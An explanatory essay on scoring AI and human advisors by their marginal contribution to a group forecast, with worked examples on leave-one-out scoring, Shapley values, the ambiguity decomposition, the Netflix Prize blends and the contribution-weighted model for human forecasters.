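# Scoring an AI advisor by its marginal contribution to a group judgment

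## Two ways to score an advisor, and how they can disagree

Many judgments that reach the public as a single answer combine the work of several advisors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's official short-term forecasts combined models from many research groups. Some doctors read scans alongside a program that also reads them. Some software sends one question to several language models (the systems behind chatbots) and merges their replies. When an AI system is one of several advisors, whoever runs the group has to decide which ones to keep, pay for or improve.

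The obvious way to judge an advisor is to check its own answers against the truth. Another is to check the group's answers against the truth with and without the advisor, and credit the advisor with the difference. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) argue for scoring language models the second way. Developers increasingly run these models in groups that debate, pool answers or route questions to one another, and a model's value there is how much the group gains from having it. Yet developers still test the models almost entirely alone, on benchmarks and leaderboards.

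How often the two scores disagree varies a good deal between studies. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) compared them for ten models that forecast US COVID-19 deaths and found that, on average, the more accurate models also contributed more. Feng and colleagues found almost no connection. They tested five pools of language models with three families of methods for combining them. In 12 of the 15 settings, a model's solo score had no statistically significant relationship with its contribution. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a contribution is a difference between two measured scores and carries the error of both. But simple arithmetic shows that the scores can disagree even without noise.

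### Scoring a single answer

The *aggregate* is the single judgment a group produces. In the simplest case it is the average of the members' answers, but it can also be a median, a vote, or one model's summary of what the others wrote. *Standalone accuracy* is how closely one advisor's own answers match the truth. Scoring either the aggregate or a single advisor requires a rule that turns an answer and an outcome into a score.

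Estimates of a quantity are usually scored by squared error, which is the distance from the truth multiplied by itself. An estimate that is off by 6 has a squared error of 36, and one that is off by 9 has a squared error of 81, so large misses count heavily.

When the advisor gives a probability, the same idea is called the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

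The Brier score has a property that matters once people or programs earn something by scoring well. Suppose the forecaster really believes 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to look decisive gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ expects

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

and only the second term depends on the report, so honesty is the best policy. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Plenty of natural-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest 70% and only 0.30 from a dishonest 100%.

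### Three advisors and a clinic

Suppose a clinic asks three advisors how many patients will come on Monday. A says 96, B says 94 and C says 109. The actual number is 100.

Scored alone, A has a squared error of 16, B has 36 and C has 81, so A is the best advisor and C is by far the worst.

The clinic, however, plans with the average of the three, which is 99.67. Its squared error is 0.11, far smaller than A's. The errors were −4, −6 and +9, which nearly cancel. (The squared error of an average always equals its members' average squared error minus their *diversity*, meaning how far their answers spread around that average.)

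An advisor's *marginal contribution* is the change in the aggregate's score when that advisor joins a given set of others. If that set is everyone else in the group, the change is called the *leave-one-out contribution*, which is the aggregate's score with everyone minus its score without that advisor. Lower squared error is better, so an advisor's contribution here is how much the error would rise without it.

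| Removed | Average of the other two | Squared error | Leave-one-out contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A (96) | 101.5 | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| B (94) | 102.5 | 6.25 | 6.14 |
| C (109) | 95 | 25 | 24.89 |

The ranking is now reversed. C, the least accurate advisor, contributes nearly twelve times as much as A, the most accurate. A and B both guessed low, so without C nothing pulls their average up. Without A, B still holds the average down, so the clinic loses very little. The same thing can happen with real forecasts. Kim and colleagues describe a week in December 2021 when the least accurate of nine models of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts contributed the most, because it was the only one to forecast too high.

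If the clinic rewarded C on its leave-one-out contribution, and C knew the other two answers, C would maximize its reward by answering 110, which makes the average exactly 100. That answer is further from the truth than the one C gave. A rule that makes honesty the best strategy for a lone forecaster may not do so when the reward depends on the group's average.

### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out contribution has a known weakness when members can stand in for one another. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes traders who each own one glove. A matched pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. In a group of three, two traders own a right glove and one owns a left glove. If either right-glove owner leaves, the remaining two traders still have a pair, so each right-glove owner has a leave-one-out contribution of zero. But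 if both leave, the group loses the dollar.

Shapley's remedy was to imagine the group assembling one member at a time, in random order. Each member gets credit for what they add to whoever is already there, and the *Shapley value* is the average of that credit over all possible orders. A right-glove owner adds a dollar only by arriving after the left-glove owner and before the other right-glove owner, which happens in one order out of six. So each right-glove owner gets about 17 cents, and the left-glove owner gets the remaining 67.

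For a group $N$ of $n$ advisors, the formula for advisor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ ranges over every group without $i$, including the empty one, $|S|$ is the number of members, and $v(S)$ is the score of the group's aggregate, where higher is better. The term in square brackets is $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the members who come before $i$, $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to order those who come after, and $n!$ orders in all.

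Other ways of averaging are possible, and the case for this one rests on a theorem. Shapley's original paper of 1953, which Cambridge University Press has put online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), starts from three axioms and shows that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies them all. In his 1967 paper Shapley names the conditions as symmetry, efficiency and additivity, and in plain words they are:

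- Symmetry: two advisors who would add the same amount to every possible group get the same credit.
- Efficiency: the credits add up to everything the full group achieved, with nothing left over.
- Additivity: if the score is a sum over several questions, an advisor's credit for the whole set is the sum of its credits on each question.

Modern accounts usually list a fourth condition separately, that an advisor who never changes any group's score gets nothing.

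Applying the formula to forecasts requires a value for the empty group, because the first advisor to arrive is credited with the improvement over having no advisor at all. In Shapley's economics an empty group earns nothing, so its value is zero. But an empty group makes no forecast, so it has no squared error. Researchers usually substitute what one could manage without advice. Feng and colleagues use a floor such as zero or chance accuracy. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026), which divides credit among the members of a panel that classifies disturbances, also uses chance accuracy. For forecasts of a quantity, Kim and colleagues suggest a naive forecast.

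Suppose, then, that without any advice the clinic would plan for 90 patients. That default guess has a squared error of 100. The squared errors of all the possible groups are:

| Group | Aggregate | Squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 90 | 100 |
| A | 96 | 16 |
| B | 94 | 36 |
| C | 109 | 81 |
| A and B | 95 | 25 |
| A and C | 102.5 | 6.25 |
| B and C | 101.5 | 2.25 |
| A, B and C | 99.67 | 0.11 |

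In a third of the orders, A arrives first and cuts the error from 100 to 16, a contribution of 84. In another third, A arrives second. If B is already there, the error falls from 36 to 25, a contribution of 11; if C is there, it falls from 81 to 6.25, a contribution of 74.75. These average 42.88. In the remaining third, A arrives last and contributes 2.14, the leave-one-out figure given earlier. A's average contribution across the three positions is therefore 43.0. The figures for B and C are calculated the same way.

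| Advisor | Arriving first | Arriving second, on average | Arriving last | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 84 | 42.88 | 2.14 | 43.0 |
| B | 64 | 34.88 | 6.14 | 35.0 |
| C | 19 | 21.75 | 24.89 | 21.9 |

A is the best advisor again and C the worst. The three values add up to 99.9, which is the whole improvement from the default guess to the full average, as efficiency requires. (The leave-one-out contributions add up to 33.2, which corresponds to nothing in particular.)

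The rows show where the reversal comes from. A greatly helps a clinic with no other advice but adds almost nothing for one that already has B and C. C becomes more useful as more advisors who guess low join the group. The leave-one-out ranking uses only the "arriving last" column, so it measures whose absence would hurt this particular group most. The Shapley value also credits each advisor for what it would do alone or in a smaller group, and the "arriving first" column is its standalone accuracy measured from the default guess. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the simplest case, a pair of language-model agents, where an agent's Shapley value is half its standalone value plus half its marginal contribution to the other. The weight on standalone value falls to one third with three advisors and one twentieth with twenty.

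Changing the default guess shifts all three values by the same amount, so it can change their signs but not their ranking. If the clinic's unaided guess had been 99, the values would be 10.0 for A, 2.0 for B and −11.1 for C, which would make C look harmful. Leaving out the empty group, as Kim and colleagues did in their calculations, removes the "arriving first" column and puts C first again, with 23.3 against 22.5 for A.

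If the clinic has all three advisors and must let one go, it should use the leave-one-out ranking, which shows that A is the one it can best spare. If it can afford only one advisor, it should hire A. The Shapley value suits a case in between, where the clinic wants to divide a fixed reward among the three, or where nobody knows yet which colleagues an advisor will work with.

The choice between the two scores often depends on how much computation they need. Leave-one-out needs $n+1$ group scores, one for the full group and one for each group with a single member missing, while the Shapley value needs a score for each of the $2^n$ possible groups. For ten advisors that is 11 against 1,024, and for twenty it is 21 against more than a million. The difference hardly matters for up to a dozen or so members when the aggregate is an average, because averaging stored forecasts takes little computation.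 But when the aggregate comes from a debate among language models, scoring each new group requires running the whole debate again. Feng and colleagues therefore use leave-one-out as a stand-in for the Shapley value, after checking that the two are correlated. They can still rank advisors quite differently, as they do for the three advisors in the clinic's Monday example.

### Why one question proves nothing

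We can't tell from these numbers whether C is a good advisor, because they come from a single outcome. C may have seen something the others missed, or its error may just have happened to offset theirs. It was useful on Monday because it guessed high, the others guessed low, and the truth lay between them. If 90 patients had come instead of 100, the same three answers would have given C a leave-one-out contribution of −68.4, because the clinic would have done much better with A and B alone.

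Real scores therefore average over many questions. Kim and colleagues averaged each model's contribution over as many as 21,800 forecasts, covering 50 states, 109 weeks and four forecast horizons. This is valid for the Shapley value because it is additive, so averaging the values from each question gives the same result as computing them once from average scores. Over many questions, luck mostly averages out, and the scores reflect each advisor's typical accuracy and the *error correlation* between advisors, meaning how strongly they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. C's contribution will persist if C regularly errs high when A and B err low, but it will shrink and may turn negative if C's errors are simply larger than theirs and unrelated to them.

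### Three choices behind every contribution score

Even a long average of an advisor's contribution depends on who else is in the group, the rule that combines their answers, and the score applied to the result, so it isn't a fixed property of the advisor. The software for forecasting groups in *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) uses these same ingredients: a set of models, a function that combines their forecasts, and a scoring rule that fits the type of forecast.

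Changing one of the other advisors can turn C from the most valuable member into a harmful one. Suppose an advisor who says 106 replaces A, and C still says 109 for the same Monday. The average of 94, 106 and 109 is 103, with a squared error of 9. Without C, the average is 100 and the squared error is 0, so C's contribution is now −9.

The combining rule matters just as much. If the clinic had taken the median of the original three answers instead of the average, its forecast would have been 96, with a squared error of 16. Removing A would leave a median of 101.5 and cut that error to 2.25, so A, whose own answer was the group's forecast, would have the worst contribution of the three at −13.75. In groups of language models, the rule can also give a member work other than answering. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which models bid for tasks, judge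 one another's bids and add to a shared memory. The smallest model earned a relatively high Shapley value on coding tasks even though the system seldom chose it to produce the final answer. A test of that model's own answers would not have measured its judging or its additions to the memory.

Replacing squared error with plain distance from the truth leaves both of the clinic's rankings unchanged but narrows the gaps. C's leave-one-out contribution becomes four times A's instead of nearly twelve. If the clinic only cares whether its forecast is within 5 patients of the truth, all three advisors have a leave-one-out contribution of zero, because the full average passes and so does the average of any two advisors. The figure of 24.89 for C is therefore specific to what C added to A and B on one Monday, under a plain average and measured in squared error.

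## The Netflix Prize: weaker models that improved an average

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. The company released about 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. It held back another 2.8 million for contestants to predict. More than 50,000 people entered, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), and the contest lasted almost three years.

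Netflix scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, measured in stars. Lower is better. Netflix used half of the held-back ratings, the quiz set, for a public leaderboard and the other half, the test set, to decide the prize. Giving every film the average rating would have scored about 1.13 on the quiz set, and Cinematch scored 0.9514. A 10% improvement over Cinematch meant scoring 0.8563 on the quiz set and 0.8572 on the test set.

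The winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was a merger of three teams. Its final entry scored 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. Cinematch also did 0.0011 worse on the test set, so most of the difference came from the test ratings being harder to predict. A rival team, The Ensemble, matched the winner's test score but lost because it submitted about 20 minutes later. With such small margins, a team had reason to keep any model that lowered the error of its combined prediction, even if the model was bad on its own.

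### How the winners blended hundreds of models

Most of the winners' models came from three families. Matrix factorization gives each film and each customer a list of numbers, learned from the ratings, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Neighbourhood models predict a rating from how the customer rated similar films. Restricted Boltzmann machines are a type of neural network. The teams built dozens of versions of each, with different settings.

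They then combined the versions in two stages. In the first, neural networks and decision trees learned to merge the models' predictions, using 1.4 million ratings that contestants could see. These methods can, for instance, give more weight to one model for customers who have rated few films and to another for customers who have rated many. Jahrer, Töscher and Legenstein found in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender System* that such methods beat a simple weighted sum on the Netflix data. Koren (2009) describes a blend of 454 models made this way in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*.

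*The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes the second stage as a weighted sum of about 820 sets of predictions, some from single models and some from first-stage blends. Fitting the weights would normally require the true ratings, which Netflix kept secret. But the leaderboard returned an RMSE for each set of predictions, which the team could use to work out how strongly the predictions correlated with the hidden ratings. The team also penalized large weights to avoid overfitting the quiz set.

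Many of the 820 sets were poor predictions on their own. *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Piotte and Chabbert, 2009) lists a model with an RMSE of 1.0411, far worse than Cinematch's. Piotte and Chabbert call some of their early models "naive, poorly motivated or even simply incorrect", but kept them because they still improved the blend very slightly. To decide which models to keep, they measured each one's leave-one-out contribution, which is how much the error rose when they removed that model and refitted the weights of the others. They typically dropped any model that improved the blend by less than two or three millionths.

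Töscher and colleagues used the same procedure to find how few sets would have been enough, and got down to 18, with a combined RMSE of 0.85628. Eleven of these were first-stage blends, the best of which had an RMSE of 0.8584 on its own. The other seven were single models, four of which had an RMSE between 0.92 and 0.932. Koren's most accurate matrix factorization model, at 0.8762, was not among the 18, but a much smaller related model, at 0.8914, was. The blends already included models closely related to the more accurate one, so it probably would have added little.

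The four weak models lowered the combined error by 0.00009 in total, while the second-best blend lowered it by 0.00141. So most of the gain came from merging strong blends. But the 18 sets beat the 10% mark by only 0.00002, and without the four weak models they would have missed it.

### Tuning a model for the blend

At first the teams tuned each model to minimize its own error. The blend that won an interim prize in 2008 still consisted of models tuned this way. Its RMSE was 0.8616 (Töscher and Jahrer, 2008, *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008*). That fall, Töscher and Jahrer's team began training its models one after another. After each pass through the data, it blended the new model with all the earlier ones, and it stopped training the new model when the blend stopped improving. The team produced 101 sets of predictions this way. Once the collection was large, training usually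 ran past the point where the new model was most accurate alone, so its own error rose while the blend's error fell.

Koren saw the same effect without automating it. One of his Boltzmann machines had an RMSE of 0.8942 after 62 passes through the data. The blend also included versions trained for 82 and 100 passes, although their RMSEs were slightly worse, at 0.8944 and 0.8952. Koren also found that painstakingly tuning a single model for accuracy did not meaningfully improve the blend. Piotte and Chabbert tuned some models, mainly neighbourhood models, to improve the blend, and the rest for their own accuracy.

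The effect of the new tuning is hard to isolate, because over the same months the teams merged, built better models and moved from one neural-network blend to many. The accuracy of individual models still mattered. In 2007 a blend of 107 models won the first interim prize with an RMSE of 0.8712, and by 2009 Piotte and Chabbert had a single model that scored 0.8713. *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) quotes the 2007 winners' advice to put most effort into substantially different approaches instead of refining one technique.

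Scoring each model by its contribution was right for winning the contest, since Netflix judged only the final blend, but it was a poor guide to which models Netflix should use because it ignored the resources needed to run them. Piotte and Chabbert expected that a commercial system could be almost as accurate with a small fraction of their models. Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico wrote in 2012 that the company had adopted two algorithms from the 2007 blend, but the later gains in accuracy had not seemed worth the engineering effort.

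### The error of an average

An equation in Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, explains how a weak model can improve an average. Call the truth $y$, the members' estimates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their average $\bar{x}$. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

$$x_i-y=(x_i-\bar{x})+(\bar{x}-y).$$

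Squaring both sides gives the squares of the two parts plus twice their product. When we average over the members, the products cancel, because distances from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

$$(\bar{x}-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

This equation explains the clinic's small error. The first term on the right is the average member error, and the second is diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby call diversity "ambiguity", so the equation is usually called the ambiguity decomposition. For the clinic's advisors A, B and C, the average member error is 44.33 and the diversity is 44.22, so the group's error is 0.11.

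Diversity is never negative, so the error of an average is never greater than its members' average error, though it can be greater than the best member's error. A new member improves the average if it raises diversity by more than it raises the members' average error. When C joined A and B, the members' average error rose from 26 to 44.33, but diversity rose from 1 to 44.22.

Diversity can also be measured without knowing the truth. Töscher and colleagues used this to estimate a blend's RMSE without seeing the ratings, using only each member's predictions and leaderboard score. When the weights add up to one, their formula is a weighted version of the ambiguity decomposition.

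Kim and colleagues apply similar algebra to leave-one-out contribution. In a group of ten, a model's own squared error has a weight of 1/100 in its contribution, while the product of its error with each of the other nine members' errors has a weight of 2/100. If all ten models are unbiased and equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the nine products together count nine times as much as the model's own squared error. The rest of the formula depends only on the other members and raises the model's contribution when they make large errors in the same direction.

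In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove that a wide family of scores besides squared error splits up in a similar way. The family includes log loss, a proper scoring rule equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The method of combining forecasts has to fit the score, and for log loss it is a geometric average.

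Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 50%. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric average of those odds is 3 to 1, or 75%. Its log loss is 0.11 lower than the two forecasters' average loss, whether or not the event happens. The ordinary average is 70%, and its advantage is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.29 if it doesn't. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) cite the extension in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* for language-model forecasts that they combine by ordinary averaging. The loss of an ordinary average is still never higher than its members' average loss, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome as well as on how much the members disagree.

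### When a worse forecast deserves some weight

The winners of the Netflix Prize could give each model a different weight. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, had worked out the best weights for two forecasts. They assumed that both are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Let $\sigma_1$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the better forecast's errors, $\sigma_2$ the larger spread of the worse one's, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two sets of errors. If the worse forecast gets weight $w$ and the better one gets $1-w$, the combination has an expected squared error of

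$$(1-w)^2\sigma_1^2+w^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_1(\sigma_1-\rho\sigma_2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, which is positive. So the worse forecast earns a positive weight exactly when $\sigma_1-\rho\sigma_2$ is positive, that is, when

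$$\rho<\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

If the spreads are 1 and 1.25, the threshold is 0.8.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the worse forecast | Error spread of the combination |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.97 |

In the last row, where the correlation is 0.9, the worse forecast's errors tend to be larger versions of the better one's, so subtracting some of the worse forecast cancels part of the better one's errors. A forecast can therefore be useful above the threshold too, if the combining rule allows negative weights, as the final Netflix blend did.

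A plain average is less likely to benefit from a worse forecast, because it gives that forecast half the weight regardless of its accuracy. With the same spreads of 1 and 1.25, averaging beats using the better forecast alone only if the correlation is below 0.575.

The weakest of the 18 Netflix sets had an RMSE of 0.9317, and it joined eight others with a combined RMSE of 0.85648. If we treat these figures as standard deviations of the errors, the weak model warranted a positive weight as long as its errors correlated below 0.92 with the combination's. That limit is generous, but high correlations are likely with film ratings because every model mispredicts when a customer rates a film on a whim.

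Netflix contestants could estimate correlations from more than a million ratings. Most groups of advisors have a much shorter record, and weights fitted to a short record can do worse than equal ones. Economists call the frequent success of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle.

### Does diversity beat ability?

People sometimes cite a theorem for the stronger claim that a diverse group beats a group of the most able individuals. Hong and Page (2004) published it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their problem solvers search for the best of many possible solutions. Each one starts from a given solution and improves it until stuck, and then another member takes over from there. The theorem assumes that:

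- no solver always finds the best solution alone;
- whenever the group has not reached the best solution, some type of solver can improve on the current one;
- one type of solver is better on average than all the others.

In a very large pool of solvers drawn at random, each type appears many times. Hong and Page prove that, for suitable pool and group sizes, a random group will almost surely outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

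The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. In the proof, the pool is so large that its best individuals are all copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck exactly where one copy would. The random group is large enough to contain every type, so by assumption it never gets stuck before the best solution. Thompson also pointed out that the theorem needs the extra condition that no two solutions are equally good.

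Hong and Page had also run simulations with small groups, in which the best individuals were not all identical and random groups still did better. Thompson attributed this to the benefits of randomness. Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the variety of the solvers' methods explains the result. But in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues found that whether random groups do better depends on the problem. In Hong and Page's simulations, the values of neighbouring solutions were unrelated, so a method that worked well on one problem had no advantage on the next. When Grim and colleagues made the values vary more smoothly, groups of the best individuals could do better than random groups.

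Thompson's objection seems right about the theorem, and the replies mostly defend the simulations. Neither bears much on averages, because in Hong and Page's model the group keeps the best solution that anyone has found, so a poor solver does no harm, whereas in an average every member's error counts. Under the ambiguity decomposition, cutting the members' average squared error by one unit lowers the group's squared error exactly as much as adding one unit of diversity.

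### Why more disagreement is not always better

Disagreement between members is easy to measure, but it may be a poor basis for choosing them. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten measures of diversity for groups of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, and checked how well each measure tracked the accuracy of the group's vote. The connection was clear in some special cases, but on real data it was weak enough for them to doubt that the measures were useful for building groups.

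Disagreement can help or hurt a majority vote, depending on whether the dissenters are wrong or right. Suppose three classifiers each get 6 out of 10 yes-or-no cases right, and they disagree on 6 of the 10. If two of the three are right on each disputed case, and all three are right on two of the remaining cases and wrong on the other two, the majority gets 8 cases right. If only one of the three is right on each disputed case, and all three are right on the other four, the majority gets only 4 right, even though the classifiers are just as accurate and disagree just as often.

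When a group's forecast is an average scored by squared error, more diversity lowers the group's error if the members' average squared error stays the same. Suppose each of the clinic's three advisors adds an independent random number to their forecast, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 patients. Expected diversity rises by 6, but the members' average squared error is expected to rise by 9, so the clinic's expected squared error rises by 3. In general, independent noise with variance $s^2$ adds $s^2$ to the average member error and only $s^2(1-1/n)$ to diversity, so the group's expected squared error rises by $s^2/n$. Wood and colleagues likewise warn against maximizing diversity for its own sake.

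The loss shrinks as the group grows, which may be why the extra training helped at Netflix. A model that trains for too long learns accidental patterns along with real ones. In a blend of hundreds of models, many of the errors from accidental patterns cancel, while the real patterns that other models missed remain.

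## Human forecasters weighted by what they add to the crowd

People who forecast elections, wars or inflation leave much shorter records than the Netflix models did, sometimes covering only a few dozen questions. Researchers long compared two ways to handle such short records, either following the forecaster with the best record or averaging everyone's forecasts regardless of record.

Following the best forecaster is risky because a short record owes a lot to luck. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. Sohn's forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. Averaging all the forecasts avoids that risk, but it gives the worst forecaster as much weight as the best.

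IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, later funded a program to find better ways of combining forecasts. With some of that money, Budescu and Chen developed a compromise that weights forecasters by their leave-one-out contribution (*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2014). The idea came from statistics, where researchers often measure how much one observation matters by deleting it and fitting the model again.

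### The contribution-weighted model

The model needs a set of questions whose answers are already known. It scores the crowd's average forecast from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, so a forecast of 50% always earns 75. The weights then come from four steps:

1. Score the crowd's average on each question, with and without judge $j$.
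2. Average the differences over the questions that $j$ answered.
3. Drop every judge whose average is zero or negative.
4. Weight the remaining judges in proportion to their averages.

If $S_i$ is the crowd's score on question $i$, $S_i^{-j}$ its score without judge $j$, and $N_j$ the number of questions $j$ answered, the judge's contribution is

$$C_j=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i}\left(S_i-S_i^{-j}\right),$$

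and the judge's weight in the next forecast is

$$w_j=\frac{\max(C_j,0)}{\sum_k \max(C_k,0)}.$$

Suppose three judges have contributions of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. Their weights are 75%, 25% and zero. If they estimate an event's probability at 90%, 50% and 20%, the model's forecast is 80%, while a plain average would be 53%. Contributions change as more questions resolve, so a judge whose weight has fallen to zero can regain a positive weight.

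### The first tests

The first data came from Forecasting ACE, a website where volunteers gave probabilities for events in politics, business, military affairs and other fields. Between July 2010 and January 2012, 1,233 people forecast 104 yes-or-no questions, answering about ten each. Budescu and Chen kept the 420 who had answered at least ten. They set aside one question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and used those weights to forecast the question they had set aside.

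An equal-weight average of the 420 judges scored 83.7. Weighting judges by their contributions raised the score to 88.3, closing 28% of the gap to a perfect score. An equal-weight average of the 220 judges with positive contributions scored 86.5, so about 60% of the gain came from dropping the other 200. The gain depends on the scoring rule and was only 7% under a logarithmic rule.

Weighting all 420 judges by their own past scores gave 77.4, which is worse than ignoring those scores. The comparison probably put accuracy weighting at a disadvantage, because volunteers chose their own questions. A high score could mean that someone had picked easy ones, whereas contribution compares each judge with the crowd on the same questions. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), tournament organizers usually adjust accuracy for question difficulty. An adjusted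 score would have been a stronger baseline.

Ten questions is also a small sample for judging a forecaster. In an earlier draft, *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen imagine a sports league where home teams win 60% of games. Someone who always picks the home team still has a 37% chance of getting five or fewer of ten games right.

A stricter test used 90 new questions from early 2012 and calculated weights only from questions that had already been resolved. Contribution weights scored 87.9, compared with 83.6 for equal weights, and did better on 71 of the 90 questions. They did worse on the 16 economic questions, where fewer than ten judges on average had positive contributions.

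Budescu and Chen then tested contribution weights on professional economists, whom the European Central Bank asks every quarter for probabilities of different levels of inflation and growth. Across 52 quarters and 90 forecasters, the weights raised the score for inflation from 57.9 to 61.0 and for growth from 53.4 to 54.5. Giving every level of growth the same probability would still have scored higher, at 57.1, because reweighting the economists could not add knowledge that none of them had.

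### Validation in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, competed in IARPA's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in teams, and randomly chose some to receive training in probability. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues tested the model on two seasons of these forecasts, using judges who had answered at least 20 questions.

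| Season and group | Judges | Equal weights | Accuracy weights | Contribution weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012–13, alone, untrained | 157 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 94.1 |
| 2012–13, alone, trained | 148 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 123 | 90.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 96 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| 2013–14, alone, untrained | 116 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| 2013–14, alone, trained | 105 | 90.7 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
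| 2013–14, teams, no facilitator | 126 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| 2013–14, teams with a facilitator | 80 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

Contribution weights scored best in all eight groups. They closed 27% to 53% of the gap between the accuracy-weighted score and a perfect score in the first season, and 2% to 23% in the second. The gain nearly vanished in the second season's teams, perhaps because people who share what they know have less private knowledge left for the weights to pick up. Accuracy weights beat equal weights in seven of the eight groups, so their failure on Forecasting ACE looks like the exception.

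Chen and colleagues also checked how much data the model needs, using the trained individuals from 2013–14 and a test set of 36 questions. With the top 20 contributors and 25 practice questions, the model scored 95.3 and closed 27% of the gap that accuracy weights left. Its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.91. When they removed judges at random instead, the model scored 94.0 with 15 judges and 40 practice questions. So a few dozen past questions can be enough, though finding the top 20 contributors requires a record for everyone else too. In *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (2016), Chen, Budescu and colleagues add that the model performed well early, midway and late in a question's life, and still did so when they added imaginary judges who forecast maliciously.

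### Contrarians, copycats and exaggerators

A little algebra shows what contribution rewards. Let $r$ be the average forecast of everyone else in a crowd of $n$, $p$ the judge's own forecast, and $o$ the outcome, 0 or 1. The judge's own Brier score beats that of the others' average by

$$2(o-r)(p-r)-(p-r)^2.$$

The judge's contribution, multiplied by $n$ to put it on the same scale, is

$$2(o-r)(p-r)-\frac{(p-r)^2}{n}.$$

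The first term, which is the same in both, is positive when the judge leans from the crowd towards the truth, and it grows with the crowd's error. The second term penalizes distance from the crowd, and contribution divides this penalty by $n$. In a crowd of 20, the penalty for a forecast far from the crowd is only a twentieth of its usual size, because the other 19 judges dilute the forecast.

Suppose the other 19 are overconfident. They average 90% on each of ten questions, but only six of the ten events happen, so they score 67. A judge who copies their average also scores 67 but contributes nothing. A sceptic who says 20% every time scores only 60, well below the 75 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The sceptic is less accurate than the judge who copies but contributes more, because including the sceptic lowers the crowd's forecast to 86.5% and raises its score to 69.

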